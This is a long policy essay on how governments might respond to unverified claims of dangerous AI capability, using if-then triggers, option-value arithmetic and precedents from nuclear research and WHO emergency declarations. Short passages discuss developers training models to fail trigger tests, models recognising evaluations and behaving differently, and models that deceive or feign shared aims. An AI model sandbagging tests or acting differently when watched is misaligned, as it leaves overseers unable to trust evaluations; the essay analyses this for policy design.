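AI companies have used their own triggers since 2023. Karnofsky calls them *if-then commitments* in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky reports that by September 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar. He argues that people can adopt such commitments without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent, because they only have to agree on what to do if a given situation arises.

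To check that argument, suppose the three advisers in the worked example all accept that the independent test has a ratio of 4 in either direction.

| | Before the test | If the tester succeeds | If the tester fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical academic | 5%: Allow | 17%: Restrict | 1%: Allow |
| Ministry's adviser | 20%: Restrict | 50%: Block | 6%: Allow |
| Developer's safety team | 80%: Block | 94%: Block | 50%: Restrict or Block |

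Whatever the result of the test, two of the advisers agree afterwards and the third is one step away from them. The argument is about half right, because the advisers can accept a common trigger without first agreeing on how likely the danger is, but they must agree on how good the test is. The academic and the safety team would also each have to accept a switch that their own estimate does not quite support.

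The companies' thresholds have had mixed results, though some did lead to action. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it had reserved for models that could substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. The company said it had not established that the model had crossed that threshold but could no longer rule out that it had. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

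The promises to hold back have been less firm. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer commits it to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fall short. Both companies had a reason, since a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But a government should not adopt a company's threshold as its own trigger, because the company sets the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the promise. The Environment Agency also revises its plan, but it has no product whose sales depend on the result.

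### When officials cannot measure the trigger

A trigger such as "the model can break into a power grid" requires a measurement that the ministry lacks, because only someone with access and skill can check it. The signposts above depend less on such measurements. Hospitals report attacks, software makers can confirm flaws, and anyone can download a freely available model and try it.

Weaker evidence can also add up. One success on the test that is right 70 percent of the time leaves the policy at Restrict, but a second, independent success would raise the chance to 58 percent and move the policy to Block.

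Officials could instead use the same trigger as the companies and act when the developer cannot rule the danger out. This is easier to observe but is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Suppose a developer would fail to rule the danger out 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and, because such proof is hard to produce, 50 percent of the time if it were overstated. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises the chance that the claim is true to 31 percent and leaves the policy at Restrict.

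If measurement is poor, the ministry will mostly stay with the policy it started with. That is tolerable if the policy is Restrict and much worse if it is Allow or Block. Restrict could also last for years because no trigger is ever met. The Thames plan deals with this by requiring a review every five years whatever the state of the river, and the ministry could set a review date months away.

### When people know where the trigger is

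A developer that knows which test leads to Block can train its model to do badly on that test. Suppose developers of dangerous models manage this half the time, so the independent tester succeeds on 40 percent of those models instead of 80 percent, and still succeeds on 20 percent of the others. Success is then twice as likely with a dangerous model as with any other, and it raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 33 percent. Failure lowers that chance only to 16 percent. The policy stays at Restrict in both cases.

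A developer that wants Allow would then gain nothing by cheating, as long as officials know that cheating is possible. If they do not know, they will take a failure to mean the chance is 6 percent when it is really 16 percent, and they will switch to Allow. At 16 percent, Allow has an expected loss of about 16, compared with 9 for Restrict. Officials should therefore estimate the ratios for a test that people are trying to beat. These will usually be lower than the ratios from a trial run.

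The ministry can announce its response to each trigger but keep the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. The US government has gone further and classified its thresholds for AI models, though a company cannot prepare for a threshold it has not been shown. A developer will find it harder to manipulate signposts it does not control, such as attack reports from hospitals. But a rival might exaggerate an attack to get a competitor's model withdrawn, so the ministry would still need somebody to investigate.

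### When the technology moves faster than the government

Planners on the Thames have time because the sea rises slowly. At Southend it rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, and at that rate would rise about 11 centimetres during a thirty-year delay. AI advances faster. Suppose the best model's skill at attacking networks, on some agreed scale, doubles every four months, and the ministry needs a year to go from a trigger to an enforced order. When the order takes effect, the best model will be eight times as skilled as it was at the trigger. To stop models at a given level, officials would have to set the trigger at one-eighth of that level, where it would catch many harmless products. If they needed only two months, they could set it at about 70 percent of the level.

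The ministry can probably shorten its own delay more easily than it can forecast the technology. Before it receives any claim, it can secure the legal power, draft the order and agree a list of vetted users. Adaptive plans for the coast also separate the warning from the decision. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, sets an early signal ahead of the trigger, and the trigger ahead of the point where harm begins. The ministry could begin preparations at an early signal and issue the order only at the trigger, so that a false alarm at the first stage would waste only some staff time. The plan should also let the policy go straight from Allow to Block, since a new model may pass two thresholds at once.

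*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a commitment that somebody might have written in 2020 to pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on that list, so companies should pause now. But nobody made the commitment in 2020, and it is easy to write a threshold to fit events that have already occurred. Someone who had written it might also have learned since then that the behaviour was less or more dangerous than it sounded. A trigger written in advance at least makes that argument possible to settle, because officials who want to abandon it have to say what they have learned since they set it.

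## The value of waiting, testing and reversible measures

A trigger helps only if the ministry can still change course when the evidence arrives. Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open *option value*. A ministry can use the same arithmetic to work out how much to pay for a test.

### Waiting in order to learn

Arrow and Fisher studied irreversible projects, such as building on wild land, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the economist Claude Henry that year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) presents their model as a choice over two periods.

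Suppose a dam would bring a country 2 points of benefit in its first ten years. After that, it would bring 10 more if the valley held nothing rare, or lose 8 if it held the last population of some fish, with equal odds. The later benefit averages 1 point, so building now is worth 3. But biologists will finish a survey of the valley in ten years. A government that waits for it gives up the first 2 points and then builds only if the survey finds nothing rare. Waiting therefore brings 10 points half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5, which is 2 more than building now.

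An analyst who forgot about the survey would value waiting at only 1 point, the average gain from building the dam ten years late. The difference between 5 and 1 is the *quasi-option value*, which is what later information is worth to someone who has not yet committed. This value is never negative, and it does not depend on the decision-maker being averse to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in a 1994 book, and economists now call this the *real options* approach. In a simple example, a factory costs 1,000 to build and makes one item a year. The item sells for 100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either 150 or 50 forever, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, the factory's income is worth 1,100 on average, so building now gains 100 on average. A firm that waits a year builds only if the price rises, in which case it gains 650.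 Since there is a half chance of that gain and it comes a year later, waiting is worth about 295 today.

Fisher argues that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value are the same idea, because waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime, and what she learns has value only because she can still act on it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them more carefully. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds for someone who waits, which is 4 points for the dam, while Dixit and Pindyck's version measures the net gain from waiting, which is 2.

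On either version, a ministry that postpones its decision for three months and does nothing to find out more has gained nothing.

### What a test is worth

If the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, the ministry's best immediate choice is Restrict, with an expected loss of 10. If it could learn the truth first, it would choose Block for a true claim and lose 10, and Allow for an overstated one and lose nothing. Its expected loss would then be 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is 8 points lower, so no test can be worth more than 8 points.

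Real tests make mistakes. If a test confirms 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of overstated ones, then out of a hundred claims, twenty of them true, it confirms 18 true claims and 8 overstated ones. The ministry blocks all 26 models, losing 10 points on each of the 18 dangerous ones and 25 on each of the other 8, for a total of 380. It allows the remaining 74 models and loses 100 points on each of the two dangerous ones among them. The total loss is 580 points, or 5.8 per claim, so the test is worth 4.2 points per claim.

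The value falls steeply as the test gets worse.

| How often the test is right | Expected loss with the test | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 10 | 0 |

The 70 percent test is worth nothing because the ministry would keep Restrict whatever the result. The 80 percent test, the simulated hospital network from the previous section, is worth hardly more. Officials offered a quick test should therefore ask what they would do after each result, and decline the test if the answer is always the same.

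Cheating similarly reduces a test's value. If developers of dangerous models can cheat successfully on the 90 percent test half the time, its value drops from 4.2 points to 0.2. A ministry should therefore be willing to spend a good deal on controlling the test conditions.

The test's value also depends on the starting estimate, but less than one might expect. The sceptical academic, who puts the chance at 5 percent, should value the 90 percent test at about 2.7 points, and the developer's safety team, which puts the chance at 80 percent, should value it at 2. They would make opposite choices today, but both should want the test if it costs less than 2 points and they agree on its accuracy.

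### Restricting while the test runs

The developer in the worked example plans to release its model in four weeks, but the test may take longer. The ministry can limit the model to vetted users in the meantime. This is an *interim measure*, which lasts only until officials have examined the claim.

Suppose the interim restriction adds 1 point to the loss because of the burden on the staff who run it and the customers who cannot plan around a temporary rule. The total is then 5.8 + 1 = 6.8, compared with 10 for choosing Restrict outright. The arrangement is better than Restrict as long as the interim period adds less than 4.2 points. If it adds 1 point, the test must be correct about 82 percent of the time to justify the arrangement.

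The United States used a measure of this kind in the summer of 2026. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Some interim measures may never be revisited. The test may slip, the official in charge may change jobs, and nobody gets blamed for an attack that did not happen. If the ministry never returns to the question, it loses 1 point for the interim period and then the 10 that Restrict loses on average, or 11 in all. The average loss over many claims reaches 10, the same as choosing Restrict outright, when officials fail to revisit about 76 percent of their interim measures. Below that rate, interim measures still do better on average, though their advantage shrinks as more of them are neglected.

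Neglect matters much more for an interim Block than for an interim Restrict. Suppose the Block adds 2 points because even hospitals' security teams go without the model. The total is 7.8, still better than choosing Restrict outright. But a Block that nobody revisits totals 2 + 22 = 24, so the advantage disappears once officials neglect about one in seven interim Blocks. This is a strong reason to attach an expiry date to a Block, and a weaker one for a Restrict.

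### Irreversible in both directions

Arrow and Fisher considered a developer who permanently destroys something. Publishing an AI model's weights is similarly irreversible, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the AI developer also loses any central point for monitoring the model's use. Hidden marks in the model may help trace copies, but they are harder to maintain once the weights are public. If Allow means publishing the weights, its expected loss stays at 20 however good the test is.

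Allow is partly reversible when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. But hospitals cannot undo an attack or recover stolen records. If the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, every 5 points of damage that attackers could do during the test adds 1 point to the expected loss. Keeping the model on general sale during the test makes sense only if attackers would be slow to use it.

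Restrictions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes in its account of quasi-option value that policy costs as well as benefits may be impossible to recover, and gives the example of fishing fleets, which are hard to convert to other uses. A blocked developer may lose its customers to a rival and its engineers to other firms before officials learn that the claim was overstated. A Block that nobody can lift loses 22 on average, and a ministry that has imposed one gains nothing from the test.

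The economist Charles Kolstad found the same thing in climate policy. If a country builds expensive pollution controls and then learns that the damage is small, it cannot immediately get its money back. In his model, this irreversibility can make early caution the wrong choice. Option value therefore favours the measure officials can undo, which may not be the strictest. In the worked example that measure is Restrict, because the ministry can move from it to either of the others.

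### When expected evidence justifies caution

Some officials say they should act cautiously now because scientists will soon know more, while others give the same reason for holding off. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when the prospect of knowing more justifies acting cautiously now.

Gollier and colleagues imagine two societies that consume a good which may turn out to be toxic. Part of what people consume in the first period remains and adds to the damage in the second. Both societies face the same risk, but one will receive better research before the second period. Gollier and colleagues ask which society should consume less in the first period.

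Expecting better research has two opposite effects on how cautious a society is today. The society will later be able to fit its consumption to the real danger, so it will be better off on average and can worry less now. But its future is less predictable, because it will react strongly to whatever the researchers find, and careful people prepare for an unpredictable future by holding back now.

The balance depends on two features of the society's utility function *v*, which converts consumption into well-being. *Risk aversion*, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. *Prudence*, −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when future income becomes less certain. Expected research justifies more caution now only if prudence is greater than twice risk aversion. Gollier and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient if the danger has only two possible sizes, as when a claim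 is either true or overstated.

In the most common family of utility functions, a single number, γ, sets the attitude to risk. At consumption *x*, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition that prudence exceed twice risk aversion becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ below 1. Economists' estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so they don't settle whether the condition holds. In one numerical example, better research cut the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4 when γ was 0.5, but raised it when γ was 2.

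Gollier and colleagues then made the accumulation irreversible, so that people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. When γ was 0.5, the best first-period consumption fell further, to below 2. When γ was 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions, so the best first-period consumption could rise or fall.

The model fits AI where harm builds up as a system spreads, for example because people keep copies. In that case, expecting to know more in three months justifies a restriction only if the ministry also shows that it could not undo a release or that it is unusually prudent in the technical sense. Officials can check only the first condition, because nobody can look up a government's γ. The worked example doesn't need γ because it compares average losses, so its case for an interim restriction depends entirely on being able to act on the test result.

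### The Einstein letter

In 1939 the US government received a private disclosure that it could not test. Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that August that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. He believed the German government was already supporting such research. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt took more than two months to see Alexander Sachs, the economist who was to present the letter. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning.

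Roosevelt appointed a committee of a government scientist and two military officers. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), the memorandum he gave the committee's chairman, Szilard wrote that nobody could forecast with any assurance whether the main experiment would succeed. The government then paid for the inquiry in steps, as recorded in the official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

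| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | Materials for the first measurements | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | Contract with Columbia University | $40,000 |
| July 1941 | Further research, after a first outside review | $267,000 |

Results from one step shaped the next. In April 1940 the committee held back firm recommendations until physicists at Columbia measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The figure was lower than they had feared, which made a chain reaction more likely, and in June an advisory group recommended about $140,000 of further work.

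The strongest evidence that a nuclear weapon was possible came from Britain. In July 1941, Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee, which concluded that a bomb made of purified uranium-235 could work. In October, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether the United States could build one and at what cost, but not to begin production without his approval, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. An American review the next month reached the same basic conclusion and put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million. The American reviewers had not seen the British report, so their agreement counted as additional evidence under Goldman's standard for a second expert.

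The first grant was roughly a ten-thousandth of that later estimate. If the physicists had been wrong, the government would have lost almost nothing, and because they were right it had a research programme it could expand. But the government moved slowly and spent little. By November 1940 researchers had spent only about $3,200 of the $6,000. A year later the government had approved a total of about $300,000 for uranium research, compared with several million for a single laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Germany never built a bomb, so the delay was not disastrous, but Roosevelt could not have known that in 1939. Larger early grants would still have been small compared with the danger he was worried about.

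The case is easier than the ministry's in one respect: nobody was about to release a bomb in four weeks, so the government could investigate without restricting anyone. The nearest thing to an interim measure was a voluntary limit on scientific publication. A first attempt in 1939 failed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join. In the spring of 1940, American scientists set up a committee to advise journals on which papers to hold back. The committee was still nominally operating in June 1945.

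### Waiting for evidence in AI policy

AI researchers have argued since 2024 about whether governments should act in small steps while the evidence builds up or wait until it is stronger. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk acting too early or waiting too long. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, adds that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. A useless rule does limited damage if officials can drop it, so this concern is mainly about measures that are hard to reverse.

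Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. In the worked example, a test has no value if it is right less than about 78 percent of the time. Waiting for a test result therefore gets harder to justify as models get better at recognising tests, unless testers improve too.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They were writing after a fight over a California bill on the most advanced models, and feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks would do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint that would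 match possible events to policy responses, much as if-then commitments do.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence stops governments from ever collecting the evidence. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list their ingredients is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

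They list fifteen such rules, including registration of advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Several would help the ministry. With a register, it would know which rivals were close to the same capability, and an independent assessment might already cover the model in question.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence tends to understate the risks, because companies choose what to publish and an absence of accidents can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and a vehicle with a one in ten chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights about 39 percent of the time. Tobacco and oil companies called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen signatories had ties to companies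 that it did not list. These ties are a fair reason to read the article carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

They are less convincing about the downside of registering a model, which they call practically negligible. They answer the fear that registration would lead to stricter rules by saying that any later regulation would come from people persuaded by the evidence. But they also describe how lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that could come up in court. A company that must record its tests may respond by testing less thoroughly, and none of the fifteen rules specifies how hard a developer has to look.

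The two sides have since moved closer. In July 2025 the same seventeen people, with three others, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers, and require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks governments to set up developer reporting that generates evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) follows Casper and colleagues in treating weak evidence as a reason to seek more, but notes that a society trying to guard against every imaginable risk would run out of resources. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best evidence and revising the rules as more comes in, rather than waiting for proof or imposing broad restrictions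 based on speculation.

Most of them would tell the ministry to test the model. They give less help on what to do with the model during the test, which the ministry has to decide first. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard of evidence to policy, but publishing the weights of a model that might break into hospital systems is at least as hard to undo as any law. If the same standard applied to both, neither the developer at 20 percent nor the ministry could justify an irreversible step, and a short restriction while the test runs would be the natural choice.

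## Pandemic declarations

Health officials already have a written procedure for reports they cannot check immediately. The International Health Regulations bind 197 states and make the World Health Organization (WHO) responsible for deciding whether an outbreak is an international emergency. States rewrote the regulations in 2005 after the SARS epidemic and amended them in 2024.

### How the Regulations treat unchecked reports

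The state where an outbreak occurs has to report it. Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a state must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. For other events, officials answer four questions in Annex 2:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
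3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. Officials do not have to know what the disease is. An unknown cause makes a report more likely, because it is a reason to call an event unusual. An event can also count as serious when almost nobody is ill yet. Officials who know too little to answer the questions should still consult WHO.

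Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues concluded in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012) that more prescriptive criteria, and training for the people who apply them, could improve the results.

The ministry in the worked example could answer questions like these without access to the model, because it knows what an attack on hospitals would do and whether one could cross borders. It would have to assume the claim was true, so the answers would help it decide how urgently to investigate, but not whether to believe the developer.

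WHO can also use unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or journalists. Under Article 9, it must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and it may keep the source confidential only where this is justified. Under Article 10, the state must reply within 24 hours and provide the public health information it has. WHO then offers to help investigate. If the state refuses the offer and the danger is large enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows. Before the 2024 amendments, WHO could do this but was not expected to.

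A state's notification to WHO starts out much like a private disclosure. WHO may not share it generally until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found evidence that control measures are likely to fail or that international controls are needed immediately. The state therefore knows in advance which conditions would end the report's confidentiality.

The Regulations define a *public health emergency of international concern* as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak qualifies, after consulting the affected state and an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whose advice is not binding. The affected state nominates at least one of the experts and may present its views to the committee, but it cannot ask the committee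 to postpone its meeting.

After a declaration, WHO's Director-General issues *temporary recommendations* on matters such as screening and travel. These are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed. A state that goes further and seriously disrupts international traffic must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months.

Since September 19, 2025, the Director-General has also been able to declare a *pandemic emergency*, a higher level of alert for infectious diseases. The disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely across several states, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action by the whole of government and society. Because a high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before the damage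 occurs. Eleven states, including the United States and Germany, rejected the amendments that created this level, though seven of them did so only until their parliaments could approve.

### Swine flu, 1976

The best-known false alarm predates this procedure. In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Government scientists found a virus that resembled the one they blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen soldiers had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested about 230 had caught the virus. Nobody found it spreading outside the base. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford announced the programme on March 24.

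The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the next health secretary. They found that the experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 percent, but nobody had asked them for a number. The uncertainty disappeared as the warning moved up through the government, and the health secretary at the time told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

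Vaccination began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the vaccinations on December 16 because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

There was a case for the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme in March. A 2 percent chance of a million deaths is 20,000 deaths on average, while vaccinating all of the roughly 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Neustadt and Fineberg objected mainly that officials decided more than they had to. Manufacturers needed to start making vaccine in the spring, but the decision whether to give it could have waited until the autumn. By then, eight months had passed without the virus turning up outside Fort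 Dix, even during the Southern Hemisphere's winter.

CDC officials had considered stockpiling the vaccine but rejected the idea because influenza might spread faster than clinics could give the injections. Russell Alexander, an epidemiologist on the advisory committee, had asked what evidence would change the decision from vaccinating to stockpiling, but the government never set such a trigger.

### H1N1, 2009

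In April 2009 laboratories identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in patients in California, while Mexico was reporting severe pneumonia. WHO's first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The Director-General declared an emergency the same day, April 25, although the committee acknowledged gaps in what it knew.

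The virus spread around the world, but most people who caught it had a mild illness. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and a later estimate put first-year deaths between about 150,000 and 575,000, which is comparable to seasonal influenza. As with GPT-2, the warning was accurate about the capability but too pessimistic about the damage.

WHO had also raised its separate pandemic alert scale to the top level in June. That scale measured how far a virus had spread, not its severity, and the change activated contracts that several governments had signed to buy vaccine. Fineberg chaired the official review, which reported in 2011. The reviewers found no evidence of wrongdoing at WHO and thought the Regulations had helped. But they criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for keeping the committee members' names secret, which had fed suspicions that drug companies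 were influencing the advice.

### Ebola, 2014

WHO published the official notification of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on March 23, 2014. A week later the charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman publicly disagreed. WHO's Emergency Committee on the outbreak first met on August 6 and 7, and the Director-General declared an emergency on August 8. By then four countries had reported about 1,700 cases. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300.

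Officials had some reason to hesitate, because cases in Guinea had seemed to be falling in the spring. According to emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015, senior WHO staff also worried in June that the affected governments would take a declaration as a hostile act.

*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that a country's need for outside help to control an event should be a primary condition for declaring an emergency, because the outbreak quickly overwhelmed health services in the region. The Annex 2 guidance already includes this need, but only as one item among many, after the number of cases. Officials can judge whether a country needs help long before they can count its cases.

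### COVID-19, January 2020

The 15-member committee on the new coronavirus first met on January 22, 2020, according to a member's account, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020). There were fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China, with 17 deaths and evidence that people were infecting one another. The Director-General thought the information from China insufficient and brought the members back the next day. They split almost equally, and the committee concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. It asked China for more data instead (Villarreal, 2022).

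By January 30 China had confirmed more than 7,700 cases, and 18 other countries had found the virus. The committee now advised a declaration, and the Director-General made one that day.

An independent panel that reported in 2021 thought WHO could have declared the emergency on January 22. It also found that most countries did little throughout February, after the declaration. Wenham (2021), in *Problems with traffic light approaches to public health emergencies of international concern*, likewise blames states' refusal to act together on expert advice. If governments wasted the month after the warning, an extra week would probably not have helped much.

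### Ebola, 2026

On May 17, 2026, the Director-General declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with the declaration. Both the committee and the Director-General concluded that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

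WHO had little evidence about the Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda. Its *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Congo, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Uganda's capital within 24 hours of each other. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that many more people were infected than had been tested. WHO treated the uncertainty about the outbreak's size as a reason to act.

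Acting early did not contain the epidemic in Congo. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases there by November 17, including 5,678 deaths, and names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response. The virus had also circulated undetected for some time. Uganda received the same warning and did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), an August report, says that Uganda had found no new cases since July 16. No one knows how many people would have died in Congo if the declaration had come in September.

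### How well the committees worked

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) checked all 66 statements that the committees had issued on nine outbreaks against the three parts of the definition: an extraordinary event, a risk to other states from international spread, and the need for a coordinated response.

The committees applied all three criteria inconsistently. They called the H1N1 and Zika events extraordinary partly because little was known about the viruses, but never used the word for MERS or COVID-19, which were also new and poorly understood. In 2016 the yellow fever committee found a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, yet advised against declaring an emergency. WHO declared an emergency over Zika although the committee's first statement mentioned neither of these criteria.

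*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* extends the analysis to 101 statements and reaches the same conclusion. Mullen and colleagues read the H1N1 committee's statement as finding that all three conditions were met, but the later study finds no explicit mention of an extraordinary event. A health ministry is unlikely to learn much from a statement of a few hundred words if two research teams cannot agree on the reasons it gives.

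The committees seem to have also considered whether a declaration would do any good. In June 2019 the committee on an Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo called the event extraordinary, noted that it had reached Uganda and asked for more foreign money, but advised against declaring an emergency after debating the harm a declaration might do. It changed its advice a month later, after a case in the city of Goma, and said that the world needed to take notice. It is sensible to consider the effects of a declaration, since a government may have no useful response to a true claim, but the Regulations do not include them among the criteria. The committees therefore had to present a judgement about consequences as a finding about the disease.

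The committees were usually not the cause of delay, as the dates show.

| Outbreak | Time before the first committee meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1, 2009 | About 1 month | Emergency at the first meeting |
| MERS, 2012–15 | About 10 months | No emergency in ten meetings |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | More than 4 months | Emergency at the first meeting |
| Zika, 2016 | 2 months | Emergency at the first meeting |
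| Yellow fever, 2016 | 4 months | No emergency in two meetings |
| Ebola in eastern Congo, 2018–19 | About 11 weeks | Emergency at the fourth meeting |
| COVID-19, 2020 | About 3 weeks | Emergency at the second meeting |

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, WHO took more than four months to convene its emergency committee, which then gave its advice within two days. In 2026 the Director-General avoided that delay by declaring an emergency before consulting the committee. A ministry faced with a claim of dangerous AI capability could do the same if its first measure were easy to undo.

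Outsiders still cannot see how a committee reaches its advice. Pielke, in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, notes that they do not even know whether it holds formal votes, and worries that national interests may have influenced the members in January 2020. The Director-General has treated the advice as non-binding. In 2022 the committee on mpox recommended against declaring an emergency at its first meeting, and the Director-General declared one after its second meeting, overruling a committee for the first time. The statement on that decision was also the first to discuss all three criteria in detail.

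### One alarm or several

The COVID-19 committee complained that it could only choose between an emergency and no emergency. The worked example shows why having only two options makes a committee more likely to split. If the ministry could choose only Allow or Block, the two would be equally good when the claim had about a 22 percent chance of being true. An adviser who thought the claim 15 percent likely would vote for Allow and one who thought it 30 percent likely would vote for Block, although they barely disagree. If Restrict were available, both would choose it.

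In 2024 states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency and added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. The new level would not have helped the members who thought January 2020 was too early. Wenham argues that extra levels don't address the main problem, which is that governments ignore the warnings they already get. The history partly supports this, but governments can also do more than WHO advises. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023) notes that WHO at first recommended against any travel or trade restrictions over COVID-19, and that nearly all countries later used travel measures.

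WHO's yes-or-no choice also applies only to the label. Its 2026 advice differs for the affected countries, their neighbours and everyone else, so the measures are already graded. A middle level matters more to the ministry than to WHO, because the ministry chooses the measure itself.

### Expiry

WHO issued its first recommendations on the 2026 epidemic on May 22, according to its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It published the second set on August 24 and the third on November 27. Going by those dates, each set lapsed two or three days before the next was published, which did little harm because the recommendations are not binding. If a legal order to keep a model off the market lapsed in the same way, a developer could release the model during the gap.

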